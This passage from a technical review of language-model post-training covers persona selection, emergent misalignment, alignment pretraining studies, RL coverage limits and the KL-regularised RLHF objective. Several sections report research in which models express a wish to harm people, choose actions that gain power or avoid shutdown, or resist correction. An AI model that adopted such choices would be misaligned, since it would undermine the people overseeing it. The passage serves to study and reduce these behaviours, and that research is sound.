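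The selection hypothesis thus holds up well for format and tone, fairly well for factual knowledge, and poorly for skills that developers train at length. Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* points out that nobody had precisely defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", so critics could take slow improvement as a refutation. It proposes a definition from algorithmic information theory that measures a task's complexity by the length of a program that performs it.

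### Characters in the base model

The essay *Simulators*, published in 2022 under the name janus, argued for a related hypothesis, that a GPT model resembles a simulator more than an agent and that it simulates the people in its text. In 2023, Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered how to use such a model safely by choosing what to condition it on. They worried, among other things, that it might predict text written by a dangerous AI.

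Marks and colleagues at Anthropic call their version the persona selection model. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, because knowing a writer's traits and aims helps it predict what comes next. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict how a training example will affect the model, a developer should ask what sort of character would give that response to that prompt.

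This explains some odd results. Models fine-tuned to write code with security holes that users didn't ask for sometimes express a wish to harm people, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect disappears if the fine-tuning prompts explicitly request insecure code, because complying no longer suggests malice. Fine-tuning on archaic names for birds led a model to answer as if it were the 19th century and to say that the United States has 38 states.

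Measurements inside the networks support the same conclusion. In GPT-4o, one internal feature strongly controls emergent misalignment, and it also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Directions from early in pretraining still shifted those traits in the finished model.

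### Objections to persona selection

One reader of *The Persona Selection Model* objected that its supporters could have explained the opposite results just as well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so a model that stayed friendly after training on it would also have fitted the theory. An author replied that the training examples look deliberate, since about a sixth of them give every user full access to a file for no reason. The author added that the theory predicts an increase in malice, but not necessarily that malice becomes common. Suppose 1% of programmers are malicious and are five times as likely as the rest to write such code. Seeing the code raises the probability that the programmer is malicious from 1% to only 4.8%. This answers the point about base rates, but not the reader's request for surprising predictions made in advance.

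Anthropic's experiments also count against the strictest version of this view, in which a post-trained model remains a pure predictor of text. In one experiment, a user announces a coin flip that will decide between a harmless probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water, and the user's sentence breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with the side that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. Its base model typically gave the two sides about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text in the user's voice. Researchers have also found internal features that exist only after post-training, though in one study these made up less than 1% of all features.

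Reinforcement learning may weaken the account further. Networks that start from random weights learn to play superhuman chess and Go with no characters to draw on, so training can create goal-directed behaviour without a persona. Marks and colleagues accept that much larger post-training runs would have more opportunity to do this. They saw no sign that their account had become less reliable during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but this is only their impression. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that in a superintelligence, even a persona with human-like values would not develop as a human does, so its values could end up unlike any human's.

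### Risky answers and the scale of pretraining

If post-training selects from what pretraining provides, it matters whether larger base models lean toward dangerous behaviour. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models on three corpora, using between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations each. They measured the probability the models assigned to risky answers in 154 sets of questions that Anthropic generated with language models.

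Answers in favour of self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication became more likely with scale, but answers that involved scheming or resisting correction mostly did not. Each tenfold increase in compute lowered the probability of answers that involved resisting correction by 0.03, 0.29 or 0.39 percentage points, depending on the corpus.

All of these averages stayed within a few points of 50%, as expected from chance. Training the largest models in the study took a millionth of the 10²⁶ operations that some laws use to define a frontier model. The results therefore give no sign that pretraining alone produces scheming at small scales, and they provide very little evidence about current models.

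### Choosing pretraining data for alignment

Several groups have tried to improve the base model itself. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues labelled pretraining text as good or bad according to human preferences and trained the model to predict text given its label. At generation time, the developer supplies the "good" label. The model still learns from the bad text, but the labels let it distinguish bad text from good.

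In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues showed that carefully filtering the pretraining corpus can leave a model with very little knowledge of chosen dangerous topics. Filtering suits knowledge that a model is unlikely to acquire without training on text that contains it. Character is harder to filter because evidence about it is spread throughout the corpus.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI affects how a model behaves when told it is an AI. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. For one, they filtered out most discussion of AI, replacing 9.3% of the pretraining data. For two others, they added synthetic articles, stories and lectures, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. Each of the 4,174 test questions offered two actions,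 one of them misaligned but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, and the other 1,503 were held out.

| Base model | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, held-out situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
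| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The benefit of the good examples carried over to the held-out questions, but the harm from the bad examples did not.

All four models then had the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. Given a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Even the model trained on bad examples ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one, perhaps because post-training can more easily suppress behaviour that the model represents clearly. Training on good examples lowered scores on standard benchmarks by two to four percentage points and did not prevent emergent misalignment.

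These percentages measure how often a small model chose one written option over another, not how an agent would act over a long task. The post-training data was also mostly about misuse by users, so it was not well suited to changing the model's pretrained answers to questions about power and shutdown.

The timing of the good examples made little difference in this study. Models that saw them throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2% for models that saw about a tenth as many, only in the last 1% of base-model training. If that holds generally, developers can adjust an existing base model with little additional training.

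Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reached a different conclusion about timing. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents. Each comment was written in the voice of the intended assistant and assessed the preceding text against a written constitution. They then fine-tuned the models on responses in the same voice. One set of models had 1.7 billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens, and another had 3 billion weights and was trained on 500 billion. On moral dilemmas that the training never addressed, models that saw the comments from the start chose the risky option less often than models that saw them only near the end. The difference was about 4 percentage points for the smaller models and 19 for the larger ones. For resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's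 refusals, late comments worked at least as well as early ones.

The two studies are compatible if late training can instil behaviour close to the training examples but not broader values. Tice and colleagues wrote thousands of documents for each covered question, and even their held-out questions concerned the same kinds of AI risk. Minder and colleagues used dilemmas that were further from their training text. But two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

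Minder and colleagues also traced values from pretraining into the finished assistant by removing every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model trained on the comments from the start still cited that article at an average of 21% of its usual rate, while a model trained without the comments never cited it. Most of the benefit on the dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning responses were written in the matching voice rather than the ordinary one.

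They conclude that post-training cannot install values that pretraining did not teach. Their evidence does not establish this, since their post-training was a single round of fine-tuning on 300,000 short conversations. Neither study tested whether the effects survive reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Even training on 60,000 harmless examples of chemistry teaching raised the success rate of one set of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, regardless of how the model had been pretrained. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%.

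## Coverage: how the starting model limits what later training can find

Reinforcement learning can reinforce a good answer only after the model has produced it. If an answer has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in k independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 0.001, this chance is 1.6% with 16 samples, the group size DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and 63% with 1,000. Reinforcement learning with small groups therefore seldom samples such an answer on any single prompt. The pretraining loss barely reflects this problem because it averages over all text, and giving a few answers far too little probability hardly changes the average.

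### The coverage profile

Chen and colleagues measure the problem with what they call the coverage profile:

Cov_N = probability, for y drawn from π_D, that π_D(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N

Here π_D is the distribution of the data and π̂ is the fitted model. Cov_N is the share of the data that the model underrates by a factor of N or more, so a low value means good coverage. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses:

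| Response | Probability in the data | Probability in the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.899 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.100 | 3 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.001 | 100 |

At N = 2 the profile is 0.40, because the model underestimates the probabilities of both B and C by at least a factor of 2. At N = 10 it is 0.10, and at N = 1,000 it is zero.

The forward KL from the data to the model is the average logarithm of this ratio, here 0.55 nats. The coverage profile describes the tail of the log-ratio by giving the probability that it reaches log N. The same average can come from slightly underestimating the probability of many responses or from severely underestimating a few, and only the severe underestimates leave responses unlikely to be found by sampling.

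The tail matters for best-of-N sampling, in which a program draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. On a task with right and wrong answers, its success rate is therefore pass@N. Suppose a target policy does well on the task, and only 5% of its responses are at least M = 100 times less likely under the model than under the target. Chen and colleagues prove that 2M · log(1/ε) draws bring the average reward to within 0.05 + ε of the target's, on a scale from 0 to 1. For ε = 0.01, that is about 920 draws.

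Good coverage is also necessary, in the sense that without it best-of-N fails for some reward function. The proof uses a reward given only to responses that are at least 2N times less likely under the model than under the target policy. If the target policy produces these responses 30% of the time, the model produces them with probability at most 0.30/(2N) per draw, so N draws succeed at most 15% of the time. On real tasks, weaker coverage can be enough. Many written solutions may lead to the same right answer, and then the model only has to cover the answers.

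### What a low loss guarantees

A low KL ensures some coverage:

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e)

With a KL of 2 nats and N = 1,000, the bound is 2/5.91, or 0.34. Lowering it to 0.10 requires an N of about 1.3 billion. Long responses require an even larger N. In the earlier example of a 500-token response with a KL of 5 nats, N has to be about 10²² to give the same guarantee. For some pairs of distributions the bound is nearly exact, so a better guarantee has to use something besides the KL.

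As an earlier example showed, the KL is infinite when a sample misses a rare event, but the loss of coverage is small. If an event has a true rate of 0.001, 61% of samples of 500 contain no positive case. A model fitted to such a sample fails to cover only the positive cases, which make up 0.1% of the data. A sample of that size would almost certainly include any event common enough to account for much of the data.

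How much a 0.1% loss matters depends on what is lost. If the positive case is the right answer to a hard problem, this model will never find it. The guarantee for later tasks weakens as good responses become rarer in the data. If they make up a tenth of the data, the coverage shortfall can be ten times as large on the task as on the data. If they make up a thousandth, a 0.1% shortfall on the data can mean complete failure on the task.

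### Why maximum likelihood favours coverage

The main theorem of Chen and colleagues concerns the model with the highest likelihood on n examples. With high probability, and up to constant factors,

Cov_N ≤ (fine complexity) / (n · log N) + (coarse complexity) / n

Complexity here is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable models in the class the developer chooses from. For fine complexity, two models are distinguishable even if their log-probabilities differ only slightly, while for coarse complexity the gap must be a sizeable fraction of log N. The fine term shrinks as N grows. The coarse term accounts for kinds of text missing from the sample by chance, like the positive cases above. Neither term depends explicitly on response length, but the KL of a fitted model can grow in proportion to it.

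The proof compares the probabilities that a candidate model and the true distribution assign to the training examples. If the candidate's probability for an example is too low by a factor of N, it loses log N nats relative to the true distribution. It can offset some of this loss by assigning too much probability to other examples, but its probabilities must sum to one, which limits the total gain. Suppose the limit is 50 nats over 10,000 examples. A candidate whose probabilities are too low by a factor of 1,000 on eight examples loses 55 nats on them, so the true distribution has the higher likelihood and the candidate cannot be the maximum-likelihood model. At a factor of a million, four such examples are enough to rule it out. The argument depends on the log penalty growing without limit as a probability approaches zero.

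The theorem assumes that some model in the class matches the data exactly (realisability) and that training finds the best model. Neither assumption holds for a real network. For a simplified class of models, Chen and colleagues show that a single pass of plain gradient descent can leave coverage that worsens with length, and that rescaling the gradients to a similar size removes the problem. They suspect but have not proved that Adam, a widely used optimiser that does a similar rescaling for each weight, has the same advantage.

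### A loss that improves while coverage worsens

Chen and colleagues also trained small transformers to find paths through layered graphs. Each graph had four valid paths, but the training data included only one of them. In 90% of the graphs, that path followed a rule based on whether node numbers were odd or even, and in the other 10% it followed the opposite rule. The prompt determined which rule applied, but only through a calculation too hard for the model to learn during fine-tuning. The KL kept falling throughout fine-tuning, but coverage improved at first and then deteriorated, because the model gave up the rarer rule to fit the common one more closely.

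To see how this can happen in an idealised case, suppose a model has narrowed each graph down to two paths, one for each rule, but cannot determine which rule applies.

| Probability given to the common rule's path | KL in nats | Success with 1 draw | Success with 8 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 0.325 | 82% | 95.7% |

The model with the lower KL does better with one draw but worse with eight. In the experiment, KL and the coverage profile predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but the profile predicted it better for large N.

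Nobody can compute the profile or the KL directly for ordinary text, so Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between saved copies of a model. For each copy, a developer counts the held-out examples to which a rival copy gives at least N times as much probability. The developer repeats this for every rival and keeps the copy whose largest count is smallest. On the graph task, this method picked better models for pass@N than choosing the lowest KL did. That task was designed to make the two measures conflict, so the result doesn't show how often they conflict in real pretraining.

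### How many successes reinforcement learning needs

The theory of best-of-N doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, whose minimal requirements are unknown. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) cites a worst-case result by Foster and colleagues for training with a KL penalty of weight β and rewards of at most R. Reaching a nearly optimal policy can take on the order of min(C, exp(R/β)) samples, where C is the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises any response's probability. If the penalty is weak and the best response starts with a probability of one in a million, training can take about a million samples.

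Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured the coverage requirement by training small models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games, which let them control everything the models had learned. In a typical game, a key opens a chest four times in five, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so a good player switches tools after about two failures. They varied how often the games showed this switch, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for completing the puzzle.

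When the games contained the switch in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 21 of 30 runs learned it. At 1 in 232 or below, none of 90 runs did, and training made the switch rarer still. The expected number of groups with at least one attempt that switched and won, calculated before reinforcement learning began, predicted success. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning the switch was one in ten when about 10 such groups were expected, one in two at 35, and nine in ten at 80. The 1-in-232 switch had been too rare for the original budget, but with four or eight times that budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it.

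A large group is more likely to contain a rare success, but a fixed number of attempts makes fewer large groups, and a second success in the same group adds little. If each attempt has a 0.001 probability of success, 102,400 attempts yield about 102 groups with at least one success when the group size is 16, but only about 64 when it is 1,024. In the puzzle experiments, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch with groups of 4 or 16, compared with 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

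*BroRL* (2025) found that larger groups helped a language model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps with groups of 16. Continuing with groups of 16 raised its score on programming tasks by 0.74 points, while switching to groups of 512 raised it by 1.48. The two findings can both be true, because when successes are extremely rare, hardly any group contains more than one, so large groups waste little.

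### Does reinforcement learning exceed its starting model?

If training mostly makes existing answers more frequent, the starting model should catch up when it gets enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k on mathematics, programming and visual problems, using Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 8B, among others. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on held-out problems from Omni-MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark.

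| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

Lucky guesses could explain part of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's successful solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for five of the six they could judge. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. They also showed that pass@k can detect an expansion in coverage, since a Qwen model fine-tuned on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored clearly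 higher than its base model at every k.

Their training runs were fairly short, so one could object that longer training would do more. In ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, developers trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for thousands of steps, resetting the reference policy from time to time, and reported solutions that the starting model could not find even with extensive sampling. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) checked the released models question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*, with up to 16,384 attempts at each question. Four of the paper's eight authors had worked on ProRL.

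ProRL's second version solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, and lost 175 that it had solved. Chance alone moves some rarely solved questions in and out of such counts, but it is unlikely to produce losses more than three times the gains. The results varied by task. On one set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, yet both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other types of puzzle, the first version of ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested. On a leg-counting task, it scored 28% to the starting model's 4% with one attempt, but 30% to the starting model's 40% with 1,024.

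Wu and colleagues also compared training methods on the same model and problems. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the model scored 41% after reinforcement learning and 36% after supervised fine-tuning when given one attempt per question. With 256 attempts, it scored 55% after reinforcement learning and 67% after fine-tuning, while the base model scored 63%.

Later work includes clear exceptions. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-weight model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. With 256 attempts, the model solved 85.7% of 300 problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after it. The trained model solved 33 problems that the earlier one missed, and missed one that the earlier one solved. The gap was still narrowing, from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the earlier model may be able to solve some of those 33 with more attempts.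 *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to search for information and found that the trained model did better with two attempts than the original did with 16. However, 16 attempts are too few to show what the original could do with hundreds.

ProRL had little room to improve in mathematics because its starting model already solved 91% of the questions at these budgets, but this explains only part of the difference between its results and AuXSpec's. ProRL solved only about 6% of the questions its starting model had missed, while reinforcement learning in AuXSpec solved 77%. The evidence supports a limit that is common in mathematics with small models and current methods, but doesn't show that it holds in general.

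### Impossible, too rare, or built from reachable steps

Part of the dispute comes from different meanings of "beyond the base model". Taken literally, the phrase describes solutions to which the base model gives zero probability, but a softmax never gives exactly zero. The sampling method can still reduce a token's probability to zero. Yue and colleagues used a common method called top-p sampling, which at each step keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. A solution that needs a token outside that set will never appear, however many samples are drawn, even though the network gives it some probability.

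A response can also be possible but too rare to find. If its probability is one in a million, it takes about 693,000 attempts to have an even chance of seeing it. If a model fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its chance of success per attempt is below about 0.3%. Raising that chance from one in 10,000 to 50% is a large practical gain, even if in theory training has only reweighted responses the model could already produce.

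New behaviour can also come from combining steps that the model already sometimes gets right. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time. It then solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts, and only 0.016% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. On one-step problems, 81% of groups do. If training on one-step problems raises the model's accuracy on each step to 90%, it will solve the five-step problem 59% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new reasoning in this way, and *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) develops a theory in which the starting model needs to cover only short blocks of a solution.

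Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, observed this in an artificial language. They pretrained a transformer on single rewriting steps, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to one symbol within 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time. On the 32 hardest, the pretrained model never succeeded in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts, because it had learned to merge steps in ways that were absent from the pretraining data, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a". It had learned a shorter procedure for something it could already do in separate steps. A test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits gave a similar result.

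Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn to combine steps without training examples that combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught models individual functions and found that reinforcement learning then taught them to apply one function to the result of another. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems did not help if the model had been trained only on single problems, but it worked well once fine-tuning had included some two-problem chains. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) had models write programs that simulate moving objects. Success on untrained combinations of familiar motions rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%, but it stayed near zero on new kinds of motion. Learning to combine skills therefore extends what a model can do mainly when it already has those skills and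 some way of combining them.

Models can also learn to use a skill in cases where it never succeeded during training. In one puzzle run by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the model never tried the alternative tool on one type of obstacle during reinforcement learning. Its probability of switching to that tool on that type still rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned the general habit of switching on other obstacles.

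The form of the input also affects what reinforcement learning can find, so some apparent limits of a pretrained model come from how developers present the task. Yuan and Xie trained Qwen3-4B on logic puzzles, showing it either the history of its moves or the current state of the board. On Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, reinforcement learning reached 2.5% with the history and 76.1% with the current board. On Futoshiki, a number puzzle, it reached 0.2% with the history and 75.0% with the current board.

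## The KL-regularised objective and its exact solution

For each prompt x, RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

where E averages over responses y drawn from the policy in training. Developers then average J over a set of prompts. The weight β converts nats into units of reward. At β = 0.1, a policy that moves 5 nats from the reference pays 0.5, so the move is worthwhile only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.5. The policy that maximises J has a simple exact formula, which control theorists knew before anyone applied it to language models.

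### Origins of the penalty

In control theory, the equation for the best way to steer a noisy system, such as a robot, is usually non-linear, and solving it takes far too much computation when the system has many parts. In *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2005), Bert Kappen showed that a logarithmic change of variables makes the equation linear for one class of problems. A program can then solve it by simulating many random, unsteered paths and weighting each by exp(−cost/λ), where λ grows with the noise. In one of Kappen's examples, a drifting particle has to pass through either of two slits. The best policy steers it between the slits at first, because the noise may carry it to one of them anyway, and chooses a slit only later.

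In 2007, Emanuel Todorov described a related class of problems. *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning*, which applies Todorov's method to a mobile robot, explains how the method makes the Bellman equation, the standard equation for the value of a state, linear. In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) rewrote Todorov's problems as the minimisation of a KL divergence. Their "free dynamics" describe how the system moves without control. The controller minimises the KL divergence from those dynamics plus a penalty for each undesirable state. The KL term represents the effort of steering, and was attractive mainly because it made the problem solvable.

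In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied the penalty to generative models pretrained by maximum likelihood. They trained recurrent networks on melodies and on character strings that encode molecules, then used reinforcement learning to reward melodies that followed rules of music theory and molecules with drug-like properties. Such hand-written rewards are incomplete, so the researchers wanted each network to retain what it had learned from data and keep producing varied output.

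Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same objective to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), using a reward model trained on human comparisons. They gave three reasons for the penalty. It encourages varied output, it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and in their experiments on style it was part of the task. Labellers in those experiments judged only the style of a continuation, such as whether it was positive and happy, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), gives only one reason: to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, in which the score keeps rising while the responses stop improving or get worse.

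These aims can come apart. A policy may stay fluent and varied while it exploits errors in the reward model.

### Deriving the optimum

For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible responses:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), both terms fit into one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The expression in square brackets is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum Z gives the tilted distribution:

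π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Replacing the square brackets with Z · π*(y) then gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, so the tilted distribution is the only optimum, where the objective equals β log Z. The proof requires Z to be finite, which is true whenever the reward is bounded above.

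The KL divergence in the last formula measures distance from the optimum rather than from the reference, as in the original objective. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) points out that any policy falls short of the best possible value by exactly β · KL(π‖π*). Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore describes KL-regularised training as matching a target distribution rather than maximising a reward. This remains true when the network cannot represent the target exactly, but the closest policy it can represent may then differ greatly from the target.

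Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the products of probability and exp(r/β) are 0.700, 0.680 and 0.369, and their sum, Z, is 1.749. Dividing each product by Z gives the optimal policy's probabilities, which are 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21.

| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
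|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.99 |

A policy that always gives response C earns a reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is log 20, or 3.00 nats. At β = 1 its objective value is therefore −1.00, compared with 0.35 for the reference policy and 0.56 for the tilted distribution.

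At the optimum, the reward minus the penalty term β log(π*/π_ref) is the same for every response. At β = 1, this is 0 + 0.56 for A, 1 − 0.44 for B and 2 − 1.44 for C, all equal to 0.56. Shifting a little probability from one response to another therefore does not improve the objective.

The penalty keeps the optimum spread out because it includes the policy's own entropy:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + E[ log π_ref(y) ]

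Jaques and colleagues also tested a simpler method that adds log π_ref(y) to the reward and leaves out the entropy term. In the example at β = 1, this sum is −0.36 for A, −0.39 for B and −1.00 for C, so the best policy would always give response A, which has the lowest reward.

### What the formula implies

The ratio of two responses' probabilities changes in a simple way:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β )

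Each extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by 2.7 at β = 1, by 7.4 at β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the optimum. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues fixed the scale by normalising the reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's outputs.

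A response with zero reference probability keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. In control theory, Kappen and colleagues use this property deliberately by letting the free dynamics assign zero probability to physically impossible moves, so that the optimal controller never attempts them. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, which applies the theory to how brains plan, imposes the same condition. A very small reference probability has nearly the same effect. If a response starts at one in a million, its reward must exceed that of the other responses by about 13.8β for its probability to reach one half.

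Language models choose one token at a time, and the best next token depends on what can follow it. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result for policies that act in steps. If the reward comes only at the end, each token's optimal probability is its reference probability times the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's continuations after that token, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

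For example, suppose the reference policy picks A or B as the first token with equal probability. After A the reward is always 1. After B it is 3 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so the average reward after B is 0.3 under the reference policy. At β = 1, the average of exp(r) is 2.72 after A and 2.91 after B. The optimal policy therefore chooses B 52% of the time, and then raises the probability of the high-reward continuation from 10% to 69%. It can favour a first token that usually earns no reward under the reference policy because it also changes what comes next.

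Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it sums over every possible response. Training instead approaches π* by taking gradient steps on sampled responses, using an estimate of the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues used a known reward to test how close training gets to π*. They estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the original model and weighting each by exp(r/β). After training on two million continuations, their policies still earned clearly less reward than the estimated optimum at the same KL, though longer training closed most of the gap. They could not make this comparison at large KL divergences, because the estimate would need too many samples.

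### The Bayesian reading

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood and rescales. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and the tilted distribution as the posterior. KL-regularised training is then variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching for the closest distribution in a family that is easier to handle.

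The analogy is exact if exp(r/β) is the probability of some event given the response. In an example from Korbak and colleagues, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1. The optimum is then the original model conditioned on its output being inoffensive. Suppose the original model writes text A 60% of the time and text B 40% of the time. If A has a 0.5 chance of being inoffensive and B is certain to be, the posterior probabilities are 43% for A and 57% for B. Halving β squares the likelihoods, as if two independent judges had both found the text inoffensive, and changes the probabilities to 27% and 73%.

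A probability cannot exceed one, so the reward in this reading cannot be positive. This hardly restricts the choice of reward, since subtracting a constant from all rewards leaves the optimum unchanged. It is harder to find an event that actually has these probabilities, and ordinary reward models don't provide one. They are trained so that the difference between two rewards is the log-odds, not the log-probability, that a labeller prefers one response to the other.

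The difference can be large. Suppose a labeller prefers response A to a benchmark response 90% of the time and response B to the same benchmark 50% of the time. Conditioning on beating the benchmark would multiply A's odds relative to B by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The tilted distribution at β = 1 multiplies them by 9, because the labeller's odds of preferring the response to the benchmark are nine to one for A and even for B. So the optimum in ordinary RLHF has the form of a posterior, but it is not the reference policy conditioned on a labeller's approval.

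Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They point out that even with a perfect reward, maximising it alone puts all the probability on the best response or responses, and that methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. Their view usefully separates choosing a bad target distribution from approximating a good one badly. But KL-regularised reinforcement learning and Bayesian inference lead to the same objective, so the choice between the two descriptions cannot change the optimum. Bayesian inference also offers little help in choosing β, as they acknowledge. The developer sets β freely, whereas a statistician derives a likelihood from assumptions about how the data arose.

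They also concede that their account doesn't explain an observation from Anthropic's 2022 experiments, in which the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF. The tilted distribution provides part of an explanation. If the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the optimum satisfies

gain in average reward = σ · √(2 · KL)

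The largest possible reward gain is then 2σ at a divergence of two nats and 4σ at eight nats. This is only an upper limit, and the formula doesn't explain why a policy in training should follow the same curve.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

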